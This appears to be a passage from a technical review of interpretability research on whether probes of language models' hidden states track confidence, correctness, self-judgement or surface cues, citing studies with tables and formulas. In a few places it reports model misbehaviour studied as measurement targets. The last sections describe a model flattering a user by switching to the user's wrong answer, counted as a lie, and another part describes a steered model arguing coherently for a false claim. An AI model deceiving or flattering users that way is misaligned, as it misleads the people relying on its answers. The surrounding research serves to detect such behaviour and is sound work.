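On factual questions, much of the probes' signal also seems to come from something simpler than confidence, namely how familiar the names are. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a sentence that only listed its names and nouns, and trained new probes on the target model's hidden states for that sentence. On the three factual datasets, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing. On GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems, they kept none of it. Familiarity could itself be partly specific to each model, since models learn from different data.

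### Models that predict themselves, and the consensus of others

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, retrained large models, instead of fitting probes, to test whether a model can predict its own success better than another model can. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Given only the question, the two predicted either model's success about equally well. When they also saw the answer, Qwen predicted both models' success better than Llama did. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it scored 83.5% on the test and Llama scored 78.3%.

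Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. This is compatible with the factual advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found, because Xiao and colleagues tested on all questions together, where agreement between models can hide a small effect. But their other main result supports the difficulty explanation. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on the graded answers of eight models predicted Qwen3-8B's own success with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a version trained only on its own graded answers. The first version had more training examples, but most were about other models, so what it learned from them must have carried over to Qwen3-8B.

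How other models did on a question is the most direct measure of its difficulty. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave six models dictionary-style definitions in English and Chinese and asked for the word, as in tip-of-the-tongue experiments with people. They counted a word as a failure if the model didn't produce it in 21 attempts. Four of the models had probe results in both languages:

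| Predictor of failure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe with shuffled labels | about 0.51 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.58–0.72 |
| Four item features, including word frequency and length (English) | 0.60–0.61 |
| The same four features (Chinese) | 0.73–0.75 |
| Average failure rate of the other five models | 0.86–0.93 |

The probe passes the random-label control easily but does worse than the consensus in every case, and in Chinese it also does worse than the four item features. Xia and colleagues therefore treat it as a practical warning signal rather than evidence of self-knowledge.

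A probe that predicts less accurately than the consensus may still read more than difficulty. The consensus uses marked answers to the same item, which the probe doesn't have, so the consensus would probably predict better even if the probe had some private information. To test whether it does, researchers would need to add the probe's output to the consensus and check whether the prediction improves.

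### Two answers to the same question

If a probe can distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, the question's difficulty can't explain its success. This test requires a model that sometimes gets the question right and sometimes wrong. The probe must also use hidden states from after the model starts writing, because the earlier ones are the same for both answers.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* applies the test to Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs its stack of layers four times for every token. The probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on synthetic logic puzzles, using only attempts in which the model had not yet stated an answer. On the first set of puzzles, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote.

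On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, the baseline also included features of the question, such as the length of the proof. The baseline scored 0.681 and the probe on the hidden states scored 0.683, a gain of less than 1% of the headroom if the ceiling is 1. Combining the two gave 0.734, a gain of about 17% of the headroom, so the hidden states may have held some information that the baseline lacked. But the 95% interval for this improvement ran from −0.006 to 0.109, which includes zero, so the result is inconclusive.

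The result was clearer for answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher than the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs. However, a simple classifier that weighted the words in the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs, so the information was also in the visible text.

Some of that information seems to be about timing. In a larger group of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer reached a conclusion first, and 52% of the time otherwise. It may have been detecting that the model concluded too early. The effect has also not yet appeared in other settings. The probe chose correctly in 53% of pairs on school arithmetic and 57% on a related version of the model, neither clearly above chance.

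### Surface cues in tests of introspection

The same confound affects experiments that ask a model to report on its own hidden states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines a task that earlier researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. Those researchers trained a probe to detect moral violations in short descriptions of actions, and split the descriptions into two groups by the probe's output. They then showed the model some labelled descriptions and asked it to label new ones. Llama-3.1-8B did this well above chance.

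The model could have succeeded by judging whether each action was wrong. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues trained the probe on randomly shuffled moral labels. The probe still picked out a direction in the hidden states, but the direction no longer matched an obvious property of the text. A model able to inspect its hidden states could in principle still report it. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. When the labels instead came from the main direction of variation in the hidden states, a classifier that saw only the token vectors from before the first layer did at least as well as the model.

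They found a similar problem in a test of conflicting beliefs, where a prompt might present evidence that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict how strongly its hidden states favoured each answer. A classifier given only the initial vectors for "France" and "Rome" predicted this at least as well as the model did.

In a third kind of test, researchers steer a model's hidden states towards a concept and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought, so the input text can't reveal the answer. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often detected the steering and rarely reported an injected thought in ordinary trials. Singh and colleagues then added trials without steering, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Both models often reported an injected thought in these trials as well. When given a separate option for a manipulated prompt, they still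 failed to tell the two situations apart. The models may therefore be responding to anything unusual, rather than to steering specifically.

Singh and colleagues argue that using information absent from the input is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. A model also relies on its hidden states when it classifies a film review as positive, but nobody would call that introspection. The same reasoning limits what the factual advantage in *Masked by Consensus* can show. A hidden state might reflect how well this particular model has learned the name "Rod Steiger", and so help a probe predict whether the model will answer correctly, without representing how likely the answer is to be right.

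## Does the probe follow correctness, the model's own judgement, or something else?

A probe may track something specific to one model without tracking that model's confidence. Researchers usually train probes on correctness, and correctness tends to coincide with self-judgement, which is whether the model says its answer is right when asked afterwards. If a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, then endorses 450 of its right answers and 50 of its wrong ones, a probe that tracks only self-judgement has an AUROC of 0.90 against the answer key. A probe that detects correctness another way, and errs on different answers, could have the same AUROC.

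The 100 answers on which the model and the answer key disagree would distinguish the two probes. A probe that measures the model's confidence should score high on the 50 wrong answers that the model endorses and low on the 50 right answers that it rejects, while a good predictor of correctness should do the opposite. Researchers have to examine these answers separately because ordinary test sets contain many more answers on which both probes agree.

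### Four kinds of answer

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, did this with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The questions were in two sets, one of mathematics problems with numerical answers and one about which actor played a given character in a film. Lu sampled eight answers to each question, kept only the questions with both right and wrong answers, and picked one of each. In a separate turn, Lu asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct, yes or no. Lu took the hidden states from the last token of the answer, before the model had received the follow-up question, so they could not contain its reply.

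Lu kept a pair only if the model's probability of "Yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers. The remaining answers fall into four cells:

- **A:** correct and endorsed
- **B:** correct but rejected
- **C:** wrong but endorsed
- **D:** wrong and rejected

Writing μ for the average hidden state in a cell, Lu computed three directions:

$$W_{\text{mix}} = \mu_A - \mu_D$$

$$W_{\text{meta}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_C - \mu_D)\big]$$

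$$W_{\text{truth}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)\big]$$

The mixed direction, W_mix, is the difference in hidden states between answers that are both correct and endorsed by the model and answers that are neither. The self-judgement direction, W_meta, is the difference between endorsed and rejected answers, calculated separately for correct and wrong answers and then averaged. The correctness direction, W_truth, is the difference between correct and wrong answers, calculated separately for endorsed and rejected answers and then averaged. W_mix is the sum of W_meta and W_truth. Lu scored each answer by taking the dot product of its hidden state with a direction. A score that tracks correctness should rank correct answers the model rejected (B) above wrong answers it endorsed (C). The ranking should reverse if the score tracks self-judgement.

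### An example with two numbers

The table uses invented hidden states with two entries each. Endorsement adds 3 to the first entry and rejection subtracts 3. Being correct adds 1 to both entries and being wrong subtracts 1 from both. The formulas give W_mix = (8, 2), W_meta = (6, 0) and W_truth = (2, 2).

| Cell | Average hidden state | Mixed score | Self-judgement score | Correctness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
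| A: correct, endorsed | (4, 1) | 34 | 24 | 10 |
| B: correct, rejected | (−2, 1) | −14 | −12 | −2 |
| C: wrong, endorsed | (2, −1) | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| D: wrong, rejected | (−4, −1) | −34 | −24 | −10 |

The mixed direction separates A from D by a wide margin, so it would look like an excellent correctness probe if we tested it only on answers where the model and the key agree. But it ranks the wrong answers in C above the correct ones in B. The correctness direction does too, because correctness and endorsement both change the first entry, and endorsement changes it more. The correctness direction still carries some information about correctness, since it scores correct answers higher than wrong ones among both endorsed answers (10 against 2) and rejected answers (−2 against −10).

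### Results on the conflict cases

Lu computed the directions on one set of questions and tested them on conflict cases from a second set. As a further check, Lu used a contrast that needs no self-judgement labels, the average hidden state of all correct answers minus that of all wrong ones. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the middle and later layers.

| Model | Computed on → tested on | Plain contrast ranks C above B | Self-judgement direction predicts self-judgement | Correctness direction predicts correctness |
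|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths → films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → maths | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths → films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → maths | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths → films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → maths | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths → films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
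| OLMo-3-7B | Films → maths | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

In all eight tests, the plain contrast ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected, and did so about as well as the direction Lu built from the self-judgement labels. This can happen because correctness is correlated with self-judgement. On the film questions, for instance, Llama endorsed 33% of its correct answers but only 11% of its wrong ones, so subtracting the average for wrong answers from the average for correct answers also partly subtracts rejected answers from endorsed ones.

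The figures in the last column are all below 0.5. The model rejected every correct answer in the conflict cases, so an AUROC of 0.167 for correctness is the same result as 0.833 for self-judgement, and it doesn't mean that the correctness direction detects falsehood. When Lu compared answers from all four cells within each question and held self-judgement fixed, the correctness direction scored correct answers higher. Self-judgement affected the score two to four times as much as correctness did, compared with one and a half times in the invented example.

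These results concern differences between averages. A classifier trained to separate right from wrong answers can sometimes find a better direction. In the invented example, (0, 1) gives every correct answer a score of 1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of the model's own judgement. Lu did not test whether trained classifiers find such directions. Even the averages gave one sign of a usable correctness signal. When Lu computed the directions on some questions and tested them on others from the same set, the correctness direction reached 0.693 for Llama on mathematics, but stayed below 0.5 in the other seven cases.

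Trained probes can disagree with a model's outputs, as they did on TruthfulQA's popular misconceptions in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. The paper counted how often two models accept the same false claim, after adjusting the outputs to accept as many claims overall as the probes did. On TruthfulQA, both models in a pair accepted 21.0% of false claims by their outputs and 10.2% by their probes. On short statements such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia", the two methods did equally well. The probes therefore improved on the outputs most where models tend to endorse falsehoods, which is where a measure of the models' confidence should have agreed with the outputs.

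Training a probe on correctness labels thus doesn't determine whether it follows the model's own judgement. That may depend on the training method and on whether the test questions resemble the training questions.

### Confidence, approval or commitment?

Lu's self-judgement direction has some of the properties a measure of confidence should have. It predicts the model's judgement before the model makes it, it is high on errors that the model goes on to endorse, and it works for both arithmetic and film casts. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the agreement between the hidden state and the later reply is convergent evidence, and the cases where the model's judgement conflicts with correctness are discriminant evidence that the direction measures something other than correctness.

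But a model might answer "Yes" for reasons other than judging its answer likely to be correct. Lu mentions endorsement and commitment as alternatives, and notes that the model may base its judgement on fluency or familiarity. Some of Lu's controls are relevant to these possibilities.

**Fluency.** Text that the model finds easy to produce gets high token probabilities. Lu removed the part of each score that was predictable from the answer's average token probability and length. The self-judgement direction still had an advantage over the correctness direction in all eight tests.

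A model may judge an answer correct because it has already given it. Lu also tested the directions on MMLU and TruthfulQA, inserting each answer option in turn as if the model had chosen it. The self-judgement direction still predicted the model's verdicts, with AUROCs from 0.544 to 0.823. The model therefore need not have selected an answer for the direction to predict its verdict, although the inserted option did appear in the model's own turn.

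On the same two question sets, Lu replaced Yes and No with the letters X and Y, and averaged the results over both ways of assigning the letters. The self-judgement direction again beat the correctness direction in all 16 comparisons, though four were too uncertain to be strong evidence. A habit of writing a particular word, such as "Yes", can't explain this advantage.

It is harder to rule out that the probe follows a general attitude of approval. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-14B 175 statements of opinion, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and asked whether it supported them. They took the main direction of variation in the hidden states, and the statements' positions along it correlated at 0.89 with the model's choices. Then they had the model judge simple claims about the order of letters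 in the alphabet. The claims' positions along the opinion direction correlated at 0.995 with their positions along a direction computed from true and false claims.

The 0.995 correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because if easy true and false claims form two compact groups in the hidden states, any two directions that separate the groups will give highly correlated positions, even if the directions themselves are quite different. The steering results are better evidence of something shared. Adding the opinion direction to the hidden states changed whether the model called news headlines positive or negative. It also changed the model's choice between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". When Lu and colleagues steered the model against the right answer in an alphabetical task, it often wrote a coherent argument for the wrong one, claiming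 in one case that "i" comes before "h".

If the self-judgement direction is mainly this approval direction, calling it confidence is a mistake. Unpleasant facts could be used to test this. A model can be certain that an earthquake killed thousands of people without approving of it, so a confidence measure should be high for that answer and an approval measure should not. Lu's later study can't distinguish confidence from approval because its answers were numbers, actors' names and option letters, few of which are pleasant or unpleasant in themselves.

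### Which answers entered the test

Lu's selection rules also limit the conclusions. A question entered the test only if the model gave both a right and a wrong answer in eight attempts. If a model wrongly answered "John Adams" every time, the test would exclude that error, although it is the clearest case of a confident mistake. Requiring both judgements to be strong also removed many pairs, leaving only 362 of 1,584 for OLMo on mathematics. Lu states that the sample can't show how common conflict cases are in ordinary use.

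The models' judgements in the sample are also odd. Llama rejected two-thirds of its correct answers about films, and Qwen2.5-14B rejected 72%. Qwen2.5-7B endorsed three-quarters of its wrong answers in mathematics. The models may be poor at estimating whether their answers are correct, or these judgements may partly reflect a general tendency to accept or reject answers. A tendency that affected all answers equally would not change their ranking, but it would move many of them from one cell to another and so change which ones count as conflicts.

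Finally, confidence comes in degrees, so a yes-or-no judgement measures it only coarsely. The pattern held when Lu included weaker judgements, but the conflict test shows only whether a direction separates endorsed from rejected answers, not whether an answer to which the model gives 0.95 scores higher than one to which it gives 0.75.

### Separate features for uncertainty and error

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for much smaller components than Lu's directions. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state h as a longer list z in which most entries are zero, and then reconstruct h from that list:

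$$z = f\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Training makes the reconstruction ĥ close to h while keeping few entries of z active. Each entry of z is a feature, and researchers hope that single features correspond to recognisable concepts more often than single entries of h do. For Llama-3.1-8B, the autoencoder turns the 4,096 entries of h into 32,768 features at each layer.

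Patel and colleagues ran Llama and Gemma-2-9B on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities for the four answer letters. They labelled the quarter of answers with the lowest entropy "confident" and the quarter with the highest entropy "uncertain", and left out the middle half. Then they compared how active each feature was in different groups of answers, and set selected features to zero while the model ran.

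| Type of feature | More active in | Number in Llama | Effect of suppression in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | uncertain correct answers than confident correct ones | 700 | the worst single feature lowered accuracy by 10.2 points |
| Incorrectness | confident wrong answers than confident correct ones | 255 | accuracy changed by −0.03 points on average over 137 features |
| Mixed | both of the above | 102 | suppressing 55 together raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut entropy from 0.824 to 0.205 |

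Suppressing random features with the same selection rule changed almost nothing. Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside the model. If so, a probe trained on one could easily fail to detect the other.

The evidence for separate incorrectness features is weak, however. When Patel and colleagues divided answers at the median entropy instead of leaving out the middle half, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features and 16.4% of Gemma's kept that label, and most of the others became mixed features. They argue that the strict cutoff picks out the cleanest cases, and note that suppressing these features had no effect. But they tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, and the incorrectness features predicted correctness hardly better than chance. Some may therefore have passed the test by luck, and suppressing those would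 also have no effect.

The contrast between uncertainty features and mixed features depends partly on screening, and the two types behave more alike after the same screening than the table suggests. The researchers chose the 55 mixed features because suppressing each one alone lowered entropy without lowering accuracy. When they dropped the accuracy requirement, suppressing the chosen mixed features together cut accuracy by 10.8 points. When they applied both requirements to uncertainty features, suppressing the 63 that passed lowered entropy by 0.38 with little change in accuracy.

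These results may not concern confidence, because suppression could sharpen the output probabilities, and so lower their entropy, without changing what the model estimates about its answer. The earlier model gave Jefferson 0.55 and three other presidents 0.15 each, with an entropy of about 1.7 bits. Doubling the scores behind these probabilities raises Jefferson to 0.82 and lowers the others to 0.06. The entropy drops to about 1.0 bit, yet the model gives the same answer on the same evidence. The large fall in entropy and small gain in accuracy in Llama resemble this case. Researchers would have to ask the model to judge its answers with and without the mixed features suppressed to find out whether those features affect confidence.

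Just three mixed features from one layer predicted whether Llama's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.787, close to the 0.805 from output entropy. The features that best predicted correctness therefore also tracked the spread of the output. A correctness probe that relies on the same features would largely measure certainty, at least on multiple-choice questions.

### Errors that resemble remembered facts

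Hidden states may also reflect how the model arrived at an answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of factual error. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is using a real association, because the two names often occur together in its training data, but it is the wrong one for the question. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston and gives "Portland" as her birthplace is guessing.

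To sort errors this way, they asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for the parents, spouses and birth dates of people listed in Wikidata. They then blocked the attention that carries information from the person's name to later tokens, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated if the change exceeded the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

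The next table gives AUROCs for separating each sort of error from correct answers in Llama.

| Method | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the answer is true. Some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers comes from the labelling method, which selects associated errors that depend on the person's name as strongly as correct answers do. But the two also responded similarly when the researchers altered the hidden states at the name and at the last token, a test that played no part in the labelling. And when the researchers trained Llama to refuse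 questions on which it had made unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused new questions with associated errors about as often as those it had previously answered correctly (28% and 29.5%).

A probe with an AUROC of 0.69 is poor at catching errors, but it might still measure confidence well. If the model treats "Chicago" as the right answer, its confidence should be as high as it is for a correct answer. Cheang and colleagues found low output entropy for associated errors, which fits this interpretation.

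The result from Cheang and colleagues fits a probe that detects recall equally well, and recall is different from confidence. A model can recall a great deal about Obama and still be unsure who one of his great-grandparents was. It can also be sure of a sum that it has worked out but never memorised. Cheang and colleagues didn't ask the models how confident they were, so we can't tell from their data whether the probe followed confidence or recall. A better test would use answers with strong recall but low self-judgement, or the reverse, just as Lu collected answers where self-judgement and correctness conflicted.

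A model also ought to be confident in errors that it repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question from four models and isolated the errors for which all 15 had the same meaning as the model's default answer. These errors did not become rarer in larger models, although inconsistent errors did. Across the four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy separated the repeated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of only 0.36 to 0.54, as expected when the samples never vary in meaning.

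P(True), the probability a model assigns to its answer being true, did better, at 0.53 to 0.75. The models therefore tended to rate these errors somewhat lower than correct answers, even though they gave the same wrong answer every time. A model can repeat an answer without being confident in it, so a valid confidence measure should also be a little lower on these errors.

Probes trained on correctness did better still, at 0.75 to 0.86, and beat P(True) in all eight comparisons. Something other than the models' expressed judgement must explain this advantage. An experiment by Tan and colleagues may help explain it. They fed answers written by Qwen2.5-7B to other models and trained probes on those models' hidden states. On science questions, the probe on Qwen2.5-7B's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B reached 0.813, and one on Llama-3.1-70B reached 0.874.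 Another model's hidden states can't contain Qwen2.5-7B's estimate of its own answer, except for whatever the text of the answer reveals. A probe could therefore detect most of these errors from a model's fresh assessment of the question and answer, without measuring the confidence of the model that made them.

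## Does the reading survive new topics, wordings and negation?

A probe that tracks familiar names, recall or approval may look like a measure of confidence on one set of questions but not on another. The output of a real measure of confidence should keep the same meaning when the topic or wording changes, a property called measurement invariance.

The probe should also be coherent in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, meaning that its outputs for a statement and its negation add up to one, and its output should rise when the preceding text supports the statement. Researchers have mostly tested these requirements on statements they supplied rather than on answers the model chose. Such tests concern the model's degree of belief in a statement, and confidence in its own answer is a special case of that.

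### Training a probe on consistency alone

Burns and colleagues trained their early probe on this kind of coherence, in a method they named contrast-consistent search (CCS). For each question, x⁺ is the text that ends in "Yes" and x⁻ the text that ends in "No". To stop the probe from simply detecting the last word, they subtracted the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did the same for "No". They then fitted a linear probe p to minimise the average over all questions of

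$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term penalises that probe by 0.25. The formula doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling was more accurate, which makes 50% the lowest possible accuracy.

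The results gave some evidence that the probe had found more than the models' outputs contained. When the researchers changed the wording of the prompt, the probe's accuracy had an average standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for the adjusted outputs. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt reduced the accuracy of one model's outputs from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading text had little effect on most of the other models' outputs.

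Even if CCS finds a belief, it can't measure how strong the belief is. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 whatever the model's degree of belief.

### Negation

Azaria and Mitchell used labelled statements about six topics, including animals, cities and inventions, to train and test their probe, a small neural network. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth to check that it worked beyond its training topics. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probe for LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta. It classified between 69% and 88% of statements correctly on a topic it hadn't seen. Levinstein and Herrmann then added "not" to statements about science and companies. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three late layers.

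| Test statements | Layer 60 (last) | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science facts | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated facts, no negations in training | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts, negated company statements in training | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Negated companies, no negations in training | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Negated companies, negated facts in training | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

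A probe that ignored the word "not" would get about 18% of the negated facts right, because it would be wrong on every fact it had classified correctly in the original version. Actual accuracy was 37% to 41%, which suggests that the probe partly ignored the word. In the second round, the probe was trained on the original version of every test statement and on negations from the other topic, and it still did poorly.

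The CCS probe failed differently. It learned to detect negation, which subtracting each group's average activation was supposed to prevent. At layer 56 it gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012. Its probabilities for a statement and its denial added up to almost exactly one, and its loss was only 0.003, yet its accuracy was 56.8%.

Later work suggests that much of the trouble with negation comes from how researchers build the probes. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 of 32 onwards, the probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. But on negated statements, probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements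 above true ones. Probes from the middle layers onwards worked on both kinds of statement.

Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers, so the choice of layer can't explain their results, but the age of their model might. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) presents preliminary evidence that only more capable models have truth directions that stay consistent under logical changes such as negation.

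### Other properties that pass the same test

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better training would not solve the underlying problem, because coherence can't single out truth. For any statement x and any property P of it, the laws of probability guarantee that

$$\Pr(x \land P) + \Pr(\lnot x \lor \lnot P) = 1$$

If P is "most people believe x", a probe could detect "true and commonly believed" in the statement and the exact opposite in its denial, and CCS would not penalise the probe.

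This example requires the probe to treat affirmative and negated sentences differently. If it applied "true and commonly believed" to both, a true statement that few people believe would get a low number, and so would its denial. But a probe that tracked only "most people believe this" could apply one rule to both and remain coherent wherever most people have an opinion. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reports that other researchers have since proved that for any CCS probe, there is another with the same loss that classifies statements arbitrarily. So the probe CCS finds depends on which differences are prominent in the hidden states. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that after the "Yes"/"No" difference is removed, the next most prominent one need not be knowledge.

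### Supporting and contradicting context

Beliefs should also change with the evidence. Schouten and colleagues placed a premise before a hypothesis and checked whether the probe's output for the hypothesis changed in the right direction. One set of examples describes pictures that the model can't see. In one example, the premise is "Four children are playing in some water" and the hypothesis is that the children are wet. The other set uses school science questions, with premises such as "New York is in the northern hemisphere". The prompt calls each premise either correct or incorrect.

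The table shows the average output of linear probes on Llama-2-7B for the hypothesis. The probes' training examples included premises, all of which the prompt called correct.

| Text before the hypothesis | Science | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting premise, called correct | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Supporting premise, called incorrect | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| No premise | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Contradicting premise, called incorrect | 0.40 | 0.19 |
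| Contradicting premise, called correct | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The first and last rows show what a measure of belief should produce. The 0.60 for science is defensible, because a model that knows where New York is may disregard a prompt that says otherwise. But the model has no such knowledge of a picture it hasn't seen, and calling the picture's description incorrect still moved the output in the same direction as calling it correct, about 79% as far.

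However, the probe may be accurately measuring incoherent beliefs in the model. Llama's own output probability for the picture hypotheses averaged 0.57 after a supporting premise that was labeled correct and 0.58 after one that was labeled incorrect.

Irrelevant text is a clearer problem for the probes, because they partly detect whether any text came first. Random characters in place of a science premise moved the output about half as far as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise moved it 58% as far. For probes trained without any premises, the figures were about 100% and 90%.

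Schouten and colleagues also intervened on the premises. In Llama-2-13B, they moved the hidden states of premises described as correct towards "false" along the probe's direction, then used the same direction to read the hypothesis. The probe's output fell for hypotheses that the premise supported, by about ten percentage points at most, and rose for those it contradicted. If later tokens had just copied the shift, the output would have fallen for both kinds of hypothesis. The model therefore seems to use something along this direction to relate one statement to the next, though the effect is small.

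### Typos, translation and harder statements

In their negation tests, Levinstein and Herrmann trained every probe on one kind of text and tested it on another. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained new probes on each altered version of the text, so that a failure would reflect the hidden states rather than poor transfer between kinds of text. They added typos and stray punctuation, put clauses in the order Yoda uses in *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

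Probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple, unaltered statements. The AUROC fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order made the text less predictable to the model. It also fell after translation, although the translated text was no less predictable. Negation did not hurt the neural-network probe once the researchers had trained it on negated text. Haller and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier negation failures to the trained probes, and the other losses to the model's brittle representation of knowledge.

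A probe can be a valid measure of confidence even if the model's knowledge is brittle. A model that can barely interpret a garbled sentence should be less confident about whether it is true, so the probe's outputs for true and false sentences should move closer together. P(True), which uses the model's own answer about whether a statement is true, also got worse, and on the simple statements it got worse faster than the probes did. To test invariance, researchers would have to check whether the probe still agreed with the model's answers on the garbled text, whether or not those answers were correct.

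The same caution applies to difficult statements. Poulis and colleagues moved from single facts to counting, such as the claim that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany, and to arithmetic with up to three operations. The model had to process each statement without writing out any steps. If it couldn't work out the answers, its confidence should have been about the same for true and false statements, and a probe that measures confidence should have a low AUROC. They did not record the model's own verdicts, so we can't tell whether this was the case.

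One of their comparisons avoids the problem. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The hidden states separated true from false, but along a direction the first probe had not learned.

Probe results also depend on whether the prompt asks the model to evaluate the statement. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the resulting probe's direction was almost perpendicular to that of the probe trained without the question. Probes trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred to simple facts with an average AUROC of 0.96 when the prompts included such instructions, but only weakly when they didn't. Perhaps the model doesn't fully assess a statement unless the prompt asks it to.

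### One direction or a sum of several

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that hidden states contain a range of truth directions, from some that work in all domains to others that work in only one. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

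Probes trained on ordinary statements did poorly on flattery. Ying and colleagues asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a user who claimed to have a PhD had endorsed a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as a lie. The probes separated these lies from honest answers with an AUROC of only about 0.55. But a single probe trained on all domains together did well on every one, and they conclude that a general direction exists even though probes trained on one domain miss it.

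That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because joint training can find a direction that works across subjects even when they share nothing. Suppose that truth changes only the first entry of the hidden state for history statements and only the second for algebra. A probe trained on either subject will fail on the other, but a probe trained on both would find the direction (1, 1), which separates true from false in each. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones. In their steering experiment on a smaller Llama model, the specific directions raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%.

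A held-out domain is a better test, because the probe can't include a direction specific to a domain that wasn't in its training data. Probes trained on four other kinds of statement had an AUROC of 0.62 on flattery in a model trained as an assistant, and 0.74 in the base version of the same model. A probe fitted before assistant training may therefore need replacing afterwards.

The flattery result has another possible explanation. Ying and colleagues assume that the model still believed its first answer, but an expert's opinion is evidence and could have changed the model's belief. If it did, a belief probe should rate the new answer as true.

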